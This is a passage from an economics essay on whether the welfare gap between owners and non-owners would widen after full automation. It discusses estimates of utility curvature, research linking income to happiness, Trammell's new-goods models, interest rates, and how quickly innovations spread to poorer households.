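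Economists also estimate θ from choices people make with real money, such as how much to save and how many hours to work. A person with a high θ wants her spending to stay steady, so a high interest rate does little to make her postpone it. If marginal utility fell very fast, a raise would make people cut their hours sharply, since they would have little use for the extra pay. *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (Chetty 2003) shows that existing estimates of how working hours respond to wages and income place a tight limit on θ.

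*New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK* (Groom and Maddison, 2018) combines evidence from saving, insurance, consumer demand and income tax. The tax method assumes that governments set rates so that every taxpayer gives up the same amount of utility, then calculates the θ that would explain those rates. This is a very strong assumption about how politicians set taxes. Still, the four methods agree fairly well, with a central estimate of 1.5 and a margin of error that excludes 1, the value in British government guidance at the time.

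At θ = 1.5, the welfare gap in the worked example still falls from 1.8 to about 0.2, but the remaining gap is no longer trivial, because it is worth as much as a raise of about $11,600 to someone living on $50,000.

However, published estimates may be too high. *Relative Risk Aversion* (2025), a literature review, finds that reported estimates exaggerate θ because of publication bias, which arises when some results are more likely than others to be published. After correcting for this bias, the average is about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. If the economics figure is right, the welfare gap in the example doubles.

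Together, the estimates suggest that θ is more likely to be at least 1 than well below 1, but they don't settle which side of the turning point θ is on. They also come from ordinary incomes and modest changes. Respondents compared a family with one twice as rich, and applying the formula to someone with 10,000 times as much assumes that θ stays the same across that whole range.

### Income and life satisfaction

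Asking people to rate their lives avoids having to infer utility from their choices. If the ratings measure utility and rise by the same amount with each doubling of income, θ is 1.

The best-known finding used to be that day-to-day happiness stops rising at about $75,000 a year. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton concluded this in 2010 from more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey, though they found that people's overall judgement of their lives kept rising with income. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, challenged the plateau by using a phone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults how they felt at random moments. Across 1.7 million answers, average feelings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, with a slope of 0.109 below $80,000 and 0.110 above it.

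The results may differ because the Gallup survey allowed only yes-or-no answers. Most people on high incomes already gave the happiest possible answers, so they could not report feeling any better. Killingsworth used a continuous scale, and only 5.5 per cent of answers were at the top of it.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) found a plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent of people. Their happiness rose quickly with income up to $100,000 and hardly at all beyond it, perhaps because money does little to relieve heartbreak, bereavement or depression. Among the happiest 30 per cent, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it.

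In *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, Arslan (2024) doubts even the limited plateau. The three researchers took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier Gallup work instead of estimating it, and their model lets the happiness of unhappy people jump suddenly at that income. When Arslan estimated the shape of the curve from the data, a straight line fit about as well as a bent one. Above $200,000, the data were too sparse to tell.

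These effects are small in any case. Killingsworth and colleagues report that median happiness differs by about 5 points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. If happiness kept rising with log income at the same rate, the gap in the worked example would double, as log utility implies, but only from about 8 points to about 16 when the owner spends 10,000 times as much as the non-owner.

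There is less evidence about the very rich. *Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) compared 33,269 Americans on a wide range of incomes with two wealthy groups of 49 and 2,129 people. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires?*, one group came from the Forbes 400 list of the richest Americans and the other was made up of millionaires from around the world. The wealthy rated their lives close to 6 on a seven-point scale, and people on low incomes rated theirs just above 4. The difference in ratings between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the difference between people on middle and low incomes.

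That ratio is consistent with each extra dollar doing less for a richer person, because an owner who receives far more dollars can still gain more in total. Going from $25,000 a year to $75,000 takes fewer than two doublings of income, while going from $75,000 to $10 million takes about seven.

The straight line can't continue forever, though, because the scale stops at 7. CBS News reports average ratings of about 4 for people earning $30,000 or less and above 5 for people earning about $500,000, so a roughly twentyfold rise in income goes with about one extra point. At that rate, people would reach 7 at around $200 million a year, and the owner with $50 billion would have a rating of nearly 9. The line would therefore have to bend even if happiness itself had no limit.

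Happiness may level off at a lower level of wealth than the 2024 study suggests. Macmillan Learning's *Can Money Buy Happiness?* cites a survey of more than 2,000 millionaires in seventeen countries, in which extra wealth above $1 million barely predicted happiness. This result deserves some weight against the 2024 study because comparing millionaires within one survey is safer than comparing them with ordinary workers from another. At lower incomes, the evidence for a logarithmic relationship seems strong. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* used algorithms that could fit a curve of any shape, and the results were still close to logarithmic in German, British and American data. The German and British curves stop at 180,000 euros or pounds a year.

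These findings don't prove that money makes people happier, as Knowledge at Wharton notes of the 2024 study. Being cheerful may help people earn more. In the 2021 data, people's sense of control over their lives accounted for 74 per cent of the link between income and feelings. A non-owner on a generous transfer might have a high income but little sense of control, because her government could cut the payment. Everyone in Killingsworth's phone sample also had a job, which many non-owners would lack after full automation.

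A comparison of rich and poor people at one date may also be an unreliable guide to what happens when everyone gets richer. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries, cites the economist Richard Easterlin's observation that average life satisfaction in the United States showed no clear upward trend despite decades of growth. One proposed explanation is that people care about their rank. If so, the non-owner in the example might gain less from her hundredfold rise in spending than the survey line predicts.

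### Stretching the happiness scale

Most of this research assumes that a move from 4 to 5 on a happiness scale means as much as a move from 5 to 6. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, show that which group has the higher average happiness can depend on this assumption. If two people in one group both answer 5, and two people in another answer 3 and 6, the first group has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. But if an answer of 6 stands for 12 units of happiness and the other values stay the same, the second group's average is 7.5. The survey can't show which scale is right, because both put the answers in the same order.

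Bond and Lang examined nine prominent areas of happiness research, and in all nine the data did not meet the conditions for ranking groups without an assumption about the scale. In the working-paper version, they add that even the Easterlin paradox appears or disappears depending on which of two common statistical distributions happiness follows.

This is a particular problem for estimates of θ. Suppose a person's rating r always equals the logarithm of her spending c. If utility is r, θ is 1. If utility is 1 − e^(−r), which equals 1 − 1/c, θ is 2. If utility is 2(e^(r/2) − 1), which equals 2(√c − 1), θ is 1/2. The same survey answers are therefore consistent with every row of the table, including the row in which the welfare gap almost vanishes and the one in which it grows more than a hundredfold.

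Other researchers, including Kaiser and Vendrik in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (2020), have replied to Bond and Lang that extreme stretching of the scale is possible but implausible. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) calculates how far a scale would have to depart from equal steps to change a published result, and uses experiments to judge which departures are plausible. It applies this method to a database of 73 economics papers with 28,522 estimated coefficients.

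That approach can help to establish whether richer people are happier, since a mild stretch of the scale is unlikely to reverse such a consistent pattern. Estimates of curvature are much more sensitive to stretching. If one extra point at an income of $250,000 were worth three-quarters of an extra point at $15,000, θ would be 1.1 instead of 1, which would be almost enough to stop the welfare gap in the example from widening.

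### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The worked example also assumes that owners and non-owners turn money into utility in the same way. Many economists have refused to compare utility between people. Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* describes how the profession came to define utility by people's preferences and effectively gave up on comparing their feelings. Kimball and colleagues met a similar refusal in their survey and had to leave out respondents who denied that $1,000 is worth more to a poor family than to a rich one.

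Suppose θ is 2 for both people in the example, but the owner gets twice as much utility as the non-owner would from any given level of spending. Growth then narrows the gap in their utility from 1.98 to 1.01, and further growth can only bring it down towards 1, the difference between their ceilings. If the non-owner has this advantage instead, her utility overtakes his.

It seems reasonable to assume that such differences roughly cancel out across large groups, since nobody has shown that people who own shares naturally get more enjoyment from the same meal. But the differences might not cancel out if owners could pay to change themselves. The Forethought essay mentions "experience size", the idea that people might modify their brains to feel more well-being in each moment. If only owners could afford this, their money would raise their ceiling, and the non-owner's distance from her own ceiling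 would no longer limit the gap between them.

### Aims that money keeps serving

In a forum exchange about whether savings will matter after advanced AI, one participant used a log utility scale with zero set at $1 a day. On this scale, someone well-off today who spends $1,000 a day has about 7 units, and the owner of a galaxy, with perhaps $10^30 a day, has about 69. The gap between these two people is about nine times the gap between $1 and $1,000 a day, though the galaxy owner isn't ten times as well off, because the zero is arbitrary. Doubling either person's resources would add 0.69 units, so the galaxy owner would still have a reason to want a second galaxy.

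Someone replied that most people would expect a rise from $10,000 to $20,000 a year to do more for their comfort than a rise from $1 billion to $2 billion. Log utility treats the two rises as equal, so the reply implies that θ is above 1. That seems right for food, housing and holidays.

It is less convincing for some other aims. Trammell's example in the Forethought essay is a utilitarian, someone who wants as much total happiness as possible, in a world where machines can turn capital into happy artificial minds. Suppose her own enjoyment from K units of machine-made goods is 10(1 − e^(−K)), and she values each unit spent on new minds at 0.1 units of her own utility. She buys about 4.6 units of goods for herself, the point where another unit adds only 0.1 to her utility, and spends the rest on minds. With a budget of 1,000, she gets 9.9 units of utility from her own goods and about 99.5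 from the minds. With 10,000, she still gets 9.9 from her own goods, but almost 1,000 from the minds.

By her own preferences, then, the owner never runs out of good uses for money, but this may not widen the welfare gap. A non-owner with the same values also wants those minds to exist, and she gets what she wants no matter who pays for them. If the owner gives to poor people instead, the gift directly raises their spending. The gap widens mainly when owners and non-owners want different things. For example, an owner might want to fill a galaxy with monuments that a non-owner would hate, and only the owner could act on her preference.

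If lifespan came to depend on wealth, as in the objection to *AI 2040*, a ceiling on utility per year of life wouldn't prevent an enormous gap in lifetime utility. With θ = 2, the owner and non-owner in the example each get nearly 1 unit of utility a year. If the owner lived for 10,000 years and the non-owner for 100, their lifetime totals would be about 10,000 and 99.

One participant in the forum exchange argued that a person can do little with a whole planet that she couldn't do with half of one. The participant conceded that the whole planet could be worth almost twice as much if it bought twice the lifespan, but only if she valued extra years almost as much when her life was already very long, and if lifespan depended on money rather than on a right guaranteed by the government.

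## New goods and the limit on what money can buy

Nathan Rothschild, a London banker, was the richest person in the world in the 1830s. He died in 1836, aged 58, of an infection that $10 of antibiotics would probably cure today. Trammell and Jones (2026) mention him in *When GDP Misleads* because his fortune, worth around 0.6 per cent of Britain's national income, could not buy a medicine that nobody had invented. *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, an article about their paper in the newsletter Faster, Please!, adds that George Washington could have sold his whole estate and still not have bought an air conditioner or comfortable false teeth.

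The argument for a narrowing welfare gap assumed that owners can only buy more of what already exists. But Trammell and Jones suppose that people as rich as Bill Gates and Jeff Bezos gain almost nothing from spending another dollar, yet do gain from inventions like the smartphone. Invention raises the utility ceiling, the most utility that any budget can buy from the goods that exist at the time. It also makes extra money more valuable to people who were close to the old ceiling. Whether the welfare gap narrows therefore depends on how fast non-owners' budgets grow compared with the range of goods.

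### A society with only horses

Trammell explains the idea in a talk, *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, by imagining a society whose only consumer good is the horse. Economists there would probably find that each extra horse adds less utility than the one before and that utility has an upper limit. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than someone with any number of horses and nothing else. If utility depended only on the amount consumed, the American would have to be consuming more than an infinite amount. Trammell avoids this paradox by making utility depend on both how much people consume and how many kinds of goods exist.

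Trammell excludes the pleasure of outranking other people from his comparison, because a person with a million horses might feel like Genghis Khan, and that could make up for having no modern medicine. He imagines that everybody's herd grows equally, so that a middle-class member of the Horde stays middle class. His intuition is that a middle-class person today is still better off. His blog post *Utility Growth and the VSL* makes a similar comparison with London. He thinks it shouldn't be controversial that a typical person would prefer enough of the goods available in 2025 to unlimited amounts of those available in 1500. This is an appeal to intuition, but anyone with a serious infection would find it hard to reject, since antibiotics weren't available in 1500.

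A new product raises the limit on what money can buy only if no quantity of older goods can serve the same purpose. A loaf of bread twice the usual size doesn't raise it, because people could already do the same things with two ordinary loaves.

### Adding up utility across goods

Trammell's model has N goods, and a person's total utility is the sum of the utility she gets from each. The utility from each good follows the constant-curvature formula with θ above 1, so there is a limit to how much utility each good can provide. A person can ignore a good she doesn't want, so a new good never makes her worse off.

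Suppose all goods cost the same. A person with a budget of c then does best to spread it evenly, because if she spent more on one good than on another, moving a dollar to the neglected good would add more utility than it cost. She spends c/N on each good, and her total utility is

U = N · ((c/N)^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ).

The ceiling is N/(θ − 1), so it rises in proportion to the number of goods. Marginal utility is (c/N)^(−θ), which depends on spending per good. Doubling her budget therefore lowers the value of her next dollar if the number of goods stays the same, but not if the number of goods also doubles.

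With θ = 2, for example, someone who spends 100 units on 10 goods has 9 units of utility, and the ceiling is 10. An extra unit of spending would add only about 0.01. With 50 goods, the same budget would give her 25 units of utility, the ceiling would be 50, and an extra unit of spending would add about 25 times as much.

Trammell and Jones use a more general version in which different goods can have different limits. They point out that such preferences can't be homothetic. Suppose the utility from x units of any good is 1 − e^(−x). A person would prefer one unit of a single good, worth 0.63, to a tenth of a unit of each of two goods, worth 0.19 together. But if both bundles grow a hundredfold, the single good is worth about 1 and the pair almost 2, so she would prefer the pair. Variety therefore matters more to an owner who already has plenty of existing goods than to a non-owner who doesn't.

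Most growth models also include new goods, but in these models enough of the old goods can make up for not having the new ones. Since a 1990 paper by the economist Paul Romer, a standard method has been to combine the quantities of different goods into one total. In one version, you take the square root of the quantity of each good, add the roots and square the sum. Someone who divides a budget of 100 equally among 10 goods gets (10 × √10)², or 1,000 units of consumption. If only 5 of the goods exist, she can still get 1,000 units by spending 200. In this model, a large enough fortune would have compensated Rothschild for the lack of antibiotics. In Trammell's model with θ = 2, she can never get more than 5 units of utility from 5 goods, whatever her budget. In economists' terms, the elasticity of substitution between goods is 2 in the standard example and 1/θ, which is less than 1, in Trammell's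 model.

In a paper abstract reproduced by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (*Growth models and new goods*, 2023), Trammell argues that the usual models understate how much growth improves welfare, because they treat having more of the old products as equivalent to having new ones. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) notes that one family of such models oddly implies that people would be better off if researchers worked on fewer goods and improved each one faster.

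In *New Goods, Old Theory, and the Welfare Costs of Trade Restrictions*, Romer (1993) blames economists' neglect of new goods on the difficult mathematics and on people's deep reluctance to accept that the world is "the result of a long string of chance outcomes".

### What new goods do to the welfare gap

Trammell uses his model to compare whole societies at different dates. The calculations below apply it to owners and non-owners at the same date, which is an original extension and not a result of his. They use a simple formula from the Forethought essay,

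u = N(1 − e^(−c/N)),

in which each of N equally priced goods gives at most 1 unit of utility and c is a person's budget. An owner with an unlimited budget gets N, so the welfare gap between him and a non-owner is N·e^(−c/N).

| Number of goods | Non-owner's budget | Non-owner's utility | Owner's utility | Welfare gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 3 | 2.6 | 10 | 7.4 |
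| 10 | 30 | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 53 | 9.95 | 10 | 0.05 |

At first the non-owner spends 3 units on the only good, and her utility is 0.05 below the owner's. Then nine more goods appear. If her budget stays at 3, her utility nearly triples because she can spread her money over more goods, but the owner's rises tenfold. If her budget grows tenfold to 30, she spends as much on each good as she did at the start, but the gap is ten times as wide because she falls 0.05 short on each of ten goods. She needs a budget of about 53 to bring the gap back to 0.05. She is better off in all three cases than at the start, so the welfare gap can widen without anyone becoming worse off.

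The gap stays the same only if spending per good rises by the natural logarithm of the factor by which the range of goods has grown. If the range grows tenfold, her spending per good must rise by ln 10, or 2.3 units, from 3 to 5.3. Non-owners' budgets must grow 1 + N/c times as fast as the range of goods. If the range grows by 3 per cent a year, the budget of someone who spends 3 units per good must grow by 4 per cent a year. The required rate falls as people get richer, to barely more than 3 per cent for someone who spends 100 units per good.

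This formula gives a more favorable result for non-owners because utility from each good approaches its limit very quickly. With the constant-curvature formula, budgets must grow θ/(θ − 1) times as fast as the range of goods, and this ratio never falls. If θ is 2, budgets must grow a hundredfold when the range grows tenfold. If θ is 1.5, Groom and Maddison's central estimate for Britain, they must grow a thousandfold.

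With either formula, if budgets only keep pace with the range of goods, the gap in utility grows in proportion to that range. The non-owner's share of the owner's utility stays the same, since 9.5 units out of 10 is the same share as 0.95 out of 1. But unlike the difference between their utilities, this share depends on where the scale puts zero, which here is a life with no goods at all.

Real owners have limited budgets, which matters if the range of goods becomes very large. Suppose the owner has 100 units to spend and the non-owner has 3. With 10 goods, the owner gets almost 10 units of utility, and the gap is again 7.4. With 1,000 goods, the owner gets 95.2 and the non-owner gets 3.0. Both can always find something new to buy, so marginal utility hardly falls, and the welfare gap is almost as wide as the spending gap.

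### Additional goods and better versions

The number of genuinely different goods may be growing much more slowly than the number of products in shops. Trammell accepts that many new products only replace old ones, and he leaves these out of N. A hundred new flavours of soft drink would do little to widen the gap between an owner and a non-owner who already has plenty of the old flavours.

Improvements are harder to classify. *Resetting the Innovation Clock* (2025) separates research, which discovers new products, from development, which improves existing ones. Its example of development is the film camera, which went from a simple box to a single-lens reflex model. No number of box cameras will take as sharp a picture as a good modern one, so a better camera seems to differ from the bigger loaf. Trammell and Jones count better goods, along with new ones, among the things that can lift the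 ceiling.

Economists can partly measure how much new products compete with old ones. *New Products*, by Mukherjee, Pellegrino and colleagues, uses the stock market's reaction to product announcements between 2002 and 2021 to estimate what each product will earn its inventor. It then uses a model of competition to estimate the effects on rivals' profits and on consumers. A product that mostly takes customers from its rivals is probably a close substitute for theirs. But the limit on what money can buy depends on whether people would still want the new product if they had unlimited amounts of the old ones, and economists can't infer that from the choices people make on ordinary budgets.

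The usual examples may also make invention look better than it is. Oi (1996) observes in *The Welfare Implications of Invention* that people remember the new things that survived and forget failures such as flavoured ketchup.

Another weakness is that the model lets people enjoy each new good without giving up any of the others. In a discussion under his post *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), Trammell says he doesn't think real preferences work this way. The Forethought essay cites people's limited time, appetite and room at home as reasons. A new film, for example, is worth only as much as its advantage over whatever else a person would have done that evening. These limits lower the ceiling for owners and probably keep the gap narrower than the formula implies. They hardly matter for antibiotics, which take almost no time and can give a patient decades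 more of it. Treatments that let people sleep less or gave them more stamina would relax the limits, and whoever could afford them would get more from every other good.

In the same discussion, the commenter Jess Riedel questioned whether it matters that a good is new, since in models like this, a good that has always been possible but too expensive for anyone to buy has the same effect as one that nobody has invented. Trammell agreed. They were discussing economic growth, but the point also matters for the welfare gap, because a non-owner can't afford a good that costs a billion dollars and an owner might. The Forethought essay also lists research into new goods among the things a very rich person might never tire of buying. If owners can pay for new inventions, the limit on what money can buy may not constrain them for long.

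A model by Trammell can illustrate this case. It has an endless range of possible goods, each worth at most 1 unit of utility. Every good gets steadily cheaper until it becomes free, and the range of free goods grows by one unit each year. Trammell gives everyone the same budget, but the model can also be solved for unequal budgets. Someone with a budget of b gets t + √b units of utility in year t, of which t comes from goods that are already free and √b from newer ones. If a non-owner has a budget of 0.25 and an owner has 25, the newer goods give the non-owner 0.5 units and the owner 5. The owner's utility would rise without limit as his budget grew. But if both budgets stay the same, the gap stays at 4.5 units even as new goods arrive, because older goods keep becoming free for both of them.

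### Whether invention can run out

Trammell expects inventions to keep raising the limit on what money can buy for an extremely long time. In the Forethought essay, he bases this on the long history of new goods and the nearly infinite number of things that advanced AI could in principle invent. He also thinks it would make sense to spend a growing share of income on research as ideas become harder to find. In his model, no quantity of old goods makes up for a lack of new ones, so research remains worthwhile even when each discovery costs more. Research has taken a rising share of income over time, which he says is harder to explain with conventional growth models.

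Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why progress can continue overall even as it gets harder within each field. In their model, a firm finds it increasingly hard to improve its product and eventually runs out of ideas. It then leaves the market to newcomers, whose new technology has more room for improvement, and long-run growth stays constant. The model shows that progress could continue indefinitely this way, but it can't establish that real newcomers will always find another technology.

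Invention could also continue forever without widening the gap forever. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2025) presents a theory in which a constant number of new goods appears each year, so the range grows by a smaller percentage each year. Suppose there are initially 100 goods and 10 more arrive each year, while a non-owner's budget starts at 300 and grows by 5 per cent a year. By the exponential formula, the gap between her and an owner with an unlimited budget rises from 5 units to about 21 after twenty years, then falls to about 2 after fifty. The gap eventually falls because the range of goods grows by a larger percentage than her budget at first, but by a smaller percentage later.

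Full automation could make both budgets grow and new goods arrive faster, since robots could invent goods as well as produce them. Trammell points out that the two can conflict. If a fixed number of researchers can raise productivity by 5 per cent a year when they all work on one good, they might manage only 0.5 per cent a year for each of ten goods. Existing goods would then get cheaper more slowly while the range of goods grew, which would tend to widen the welfare gap. Robots could greatly increase the number of researchers, so this conflict might not last. Trammell says he has no idea how people will value variety against quantity once output has grown roughly a thousandfold.

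### Interest rates and attitudes to risk

Counting products can't show how fast the number of kinds of goods has grown, because the count also includes new flavours of existing goods. Trammell suggests estimating this growth rate from financial behaviour instead.

He starts with two choices that are hard to reconcile in standard theory, where the same θ governs both. People hold bonds although shares have returned much more, which suggests that they strongly dislike risk and that θ is high. They also save at modest interest rates although they expect to be richer later, which suggests that θ is low, since someone with a high θ would have little use for extra money in a richer future. New goods could explain the difference. If a person's income tripled today, she might soon run out of things to buy, but she may expect to have more to spend it on in thirty years.

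If utility depends only on total consumption, the interest rate that makes people content with their level of saving is

r = δ + θ·g,

where δ is the rate at which they discount the future and g is the growth rate of consumption. In Trammell's model, marginal utility falls only when spending per good rises, so the formula becomes

r = δ + θ·(g − n),

where n is the growth rate of the range of goods. Suppose consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, people discount the future by 1 per cent a year, the interest rate is 4 per cent, and attitudes to risk imply that θ is 3. Spending per good must then be growing by 1 per cent a year, and the range of goods by the other 1 per cent. An economist who ignored new goods would conclude from the same interest rate that θ was only 1.5.

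Actual interest rates would imply even faster growth in the range of goods. Trammell and Jones use an average real interest rate of 0.9 per cent for the United States between 1940 and 2024, a discount rate of 1 per cent and consumption growth of about 2 per cent. With these figures, the formula implies that the range grew by about 2 per cent a year whatever θ is, so spending per good did not rise in 84 years. If non-owners' budgets grew no faster than average, they would have moved further from the ceiling throughout that period. But this result depends heavily on the interest rate. At 3.9 per cent, the highest rate that Trammell and Jones test, the range grew by about 1 per cent a year if θ is 3 and hardly at all if θ is 1.5.

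People's dislike of risk also may not exceed their dislike of uneven spending. In *Publication Bias in Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, Havranek (2013) examined 2,735 estimates of how readily people shift spending between years. After correcting for publication bias, he estimated 0.3 to 0.4 for asset owners, which implies a θ of about 2.5 to 3.3. *Relative Risk Aversion*, which covers only studies that separate the two attitudes, reports a lower average for risk in economics and a range in finance that includes these values, so there may be no difference to explain.

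These estimates could still fit Trammell's model. Economists often measure this willingness by how much spending growth changes when interest rates change. If the range of goods grows steadily, this method gives the true θ, and new goods affect only the average level of interest rates. With θ at 3, growth at 2 per cent and a discount rate of 1 per cent, the standard formula gives an interest rate of 7 per cent, far above the rate that Trammell and Jones use. The low interest rates seen so far may therefore be the strongest financial evidence for new goods.

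But low interest rates and cautious investors have several other explanations. Scanlon (2019), in *New goods and asset prices*, supports the new-goods explanation. In Scanlon's model, growth in the number of product groups raises the future value of money, which encourages saving and lowers interest rates. Variation in the growth of brands and quality makes consumption riskier, so investors demand a higher return on shares.

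Other economists explain the puzzle without new goods. Some treat dislike of risk and dislike of uneven spending as separate preferences. In a 1994 model by Galí, people want to keep up with others, so someone who expects to be three times richer in thirty years will still value extra money if her neighbours will be three times richer too. Habit could have a similar effect if people develop expensive tastes as their incomes grow. *Expected Returns and Business Cycle* presents a habit model with luxuries and basic goods that matches both the interest rate on safe assets and the extra return on shares. Trammell also considers that people may save in case of an economic catastrophe of a kind the United States has not had since 1940. He doesn't claim that new goods are probably the right explanation for the financial puzzles.

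These explanations have different consequences for the welfare gap. If new goods keep money valuable, owners gain real advantages by spending it. If habit keeps it valuable, an owner may need his luxuries just to feel as well off as he did before, and his advantage over a non-owner could be much smaller than one would expect from his spending. If people mainly want to keep up with others, part of the owner's gain may come at the non-owner's expense.

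Even if we knew the right explanation of interest rates, we could not use it to work out how far the ceiling has risen. Trammell points out that people's attitudes to risk show only the curvature of utility at one date, and their saving shows only how marginal utility changes between dates. If everyone's utility rose by 5 units each year regardless of what they spent, nobody would save or invest any differently.

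## How soon new goods reach people who are not rich

Real inventions rarely spread as they do in the formulas for new goods, where owners and non-owners can buy every good at the same price from the day it is invented. The first hand-held mobile phone on sale in the United States cost about $4,000 in 1983, so for years it expanded what the rich could buy and did nothing for most other people.

Delays in getting new goods add to the welfare gap even if everyone eventually gets every good. Suppose inventors come up with one important good a year, each good adds 1 unit of utility a year to the life of anyone who has it, and non-owners get each good 20 years after owners. Owners then always have 20 goods that non-owners lack, so the delay adds a constant 20 units a year to the gap, although non-owners' lives improve every year. If full automation raised the pace of invention to ten goods a year,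 the same delay would add 200 units a year, and the delay would have to fall to two years to keep the figure at 20.

### Luxuries that become cheap

Ford charged $850 for the Model T in 1908 and sold 5,986 of them. By 1916, after Ford had introduced the assembly line, the price was $360 and sales were 577,036, according to *A theoretical account for the rise of mass production*.

Rich people often cover the cost of designing a new good by buying the first, clumsy versions at high prices. Manufacturers learn to make the good more cheaply as they make more of it, and larger sales spread the cost of a factory over more units. Lower prices then bring in less wealthy buyers, whose purchases reduce costs further.

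Matsuyama (2002), in *The Rise of Mass Consumption Societies*, built a model in which industries take off one after another. When one good becomes cheap, households have money left over for the next, which gives that industry enough customers to start lowering its costs through production experience. The process works only if incomes are neither too equal nor too unequal. If nobody is rich, nobody buys the first expensive cars. If the gap below the rich is too wide, the price never falls far enough for the next group to buy the good. Full automation seems much more likely to make incomes too unequal than too equal.

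Firms also have to choose to make a good cheaper. In a model by Foellmi, Wuergler and Zweimüller (2013), firms can spend their research money on new luxuries for the rich or on turning existing luxuries into mass products.

The wait depends much more on how fast the price falls than on how rich the owners are. Suppose an owner and a non-owner would each buy a good once its price fell to the same fraction of their budget, and the owner's budget is R times the non-owner's. If the price falls at a steady rate p, the non-owner can buy the good ln(R)/p years after the owner can. The Model T's price fell by about 10 per cent a year between 1908 and 1916. At that rate, someone with a hundredth of the owner's budget would wait about 43 years, and someone with a ten-thousandth would wait 86. Growth in the non-owner's budget shortens the wait just as a falling price does.

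Waits have varied widely. American telephone service began in 1877, but according to census figures only about a third of homes had a telephone in 1920, and about half did by the mid-1940s. Mobile phones spread faster. By 2008, 25 years after the $4,000 model, the International Telecommunication Union counted more than one mobile subscription for every two people in the world. ChatGPT had a free version from its launch in November 2022, and OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly users less than three years later.

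A government can take the place of rich early customers when it wants a good badly enough. Penicillin cost about $20 a dose in 1943 and about 55 cents by 1946. The American government wanted the drug for its troops and helped drug companies produce it in bulk, while rich buyers had little to do with the fall in price.

Other goods never become cheap. Concorde carried paying passengers from 1976 to 2003 without reaching the mass market. A good may stay expensive because it needs too much fuel, land or skilled work, or because a patent or trade secret lets one firm keep the price high. Forethought suggests that once everything else is plentiful, a large share of spending could go to things such as patented goods and inventions that nobody can yet mass-produce. Owners with little else to buy might then bid up the early price of a new good much further than rich people do now.

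Full automation could shorten the technical part of the delay, since robots can build factories quickly and share what they learn, but it wouldn't shorten patents, which normally last 20 years from filing. If invention became ten times as fast and patent law stayed the same, ten times as many goods would be under patent at any moment.

### Invention that follows growing demand

Some new products are designed for richer customers. Jaravel (2018), in *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations*, measured how much this matters in American shops, mainly using data from a panel of about 50,000 households that scanned the barcodes of their shopping between 2004 and 2015. Jaravel sorted the households into five income groups, from under about $20,000 to over about $100,000, and compared how the prices each group paid for the same products changed from one year to the next.

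| Average yearly change in prices, 2004–2015 | Poorest group | Richest group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products on sale in both years | +1.87% | +1.21% | 0.66 points |
| After counting the value of new products | +0.54% | −0.35% | 0.88 points |

New products helped both groups but helped the rich more. A difference of 0.88 points a year adds up to about 10 per cent over the eleven years, so the gap between the groups in what their money could buy grew faster than the gap in dollars.

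Earlier researchers had found a similar difference and blamed the recession that began in 2007, suggesting that richer households could save money by switching to cheaper products. Jaravel found the difference before, during and after the recession, and it was almost the same size under price indices that ignore such switching.

Jaravel's explanation is that richer households' total spending grew faster, so firms introduced more products for them, and the extra competition held down the prices of existing products. The first evidence for this is correlational. Households in the richest group spent nearly 10 per cent of their money on new products, against about 8 per cent in the poorest, and prices rose more slowly in faster-growing parts of the market. But a good new product can also create its own demand, so these correlations alone can't show that growing demand caused firms to introduce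 new products.

To separate the two, Jaravel looked for changes in demand that had nothing to do with the products. He divided households into 7,326 groups by age, education, race, state and whether they had children, and recorded what each group bought at the start of the period. He then used census surveys to see which groups had grown. Many baby boomers were retiring, for example, so demand should have risen for whatever older people already tended to buy, whether or not those products had improved. Because older shoppers might be slower to try new things, he checked that the results held when he compared only groups of the same age.

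When demand for a type of product grew 1 percentage point faster for this reason, inflation was 0.42 points lower for its existing products and 0.62 points lower when new products were included. Falling profit margins explain between half and all of the effect on existing products, depending on how firms compete. Jaravel then applied these estimates to the actual changes in American incomes and calculated that their effect on prices accounts for just over half of the difference in inflation between rich and poor.

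He also compared states to test whether firms respond to the size of a market or to its growth. Product variety did not grow faster in markets that started out larger, and inflation was no lower there. Only growth in demand had an effect. If this holds after full automation, firms could invent plenty of products for non-owners even if non-owners accounted for a small share of total spending, as long as their spending kept growing quickly. If a government froze their transfers, non-owners would miss out on new products as well as on more of the old ones.

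The data cover only goods such as ricotta, pet litter and hair dye, which make up about 7 to 13 per cent of household spending. In cruder data on everything people buy, the inflation difference was smaller, at about 0.37 percentage points a year. Jaravel accepts that goods such as cars and electronics may follow the older pattern, in which the rich buy first and everyone else later.

The two patterns can also occur together. Organic spinach cost 60 per cent more than ordinary spinach in 2004 but only 7 per cent more in 2015, after years of fast growth in organic sales to richer households. Richer households gained first because they were already buying organic spinach, but the lower price also made it affordable for people who had never bought it.

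In *Transforming Luxuries into Necessities*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) link barcode data to companies' patents and accounts. They find that new products start out expensive and sell mainly to high-income households, then spread to poorer ones as prices fall and rivals enter. Companies with richer customers also patent more. Greater inequality is associated with less innovation, especially among companies that sell to low-income households, so the poor may have to wait longer for cheaper goods. In their growth model, returning after-tax inequality to its 1970s level would benefit more than 99.5 per cent of households and raise average welfare by about 70 per cent. This large gain depends on how the model represents the response of research to incomes.

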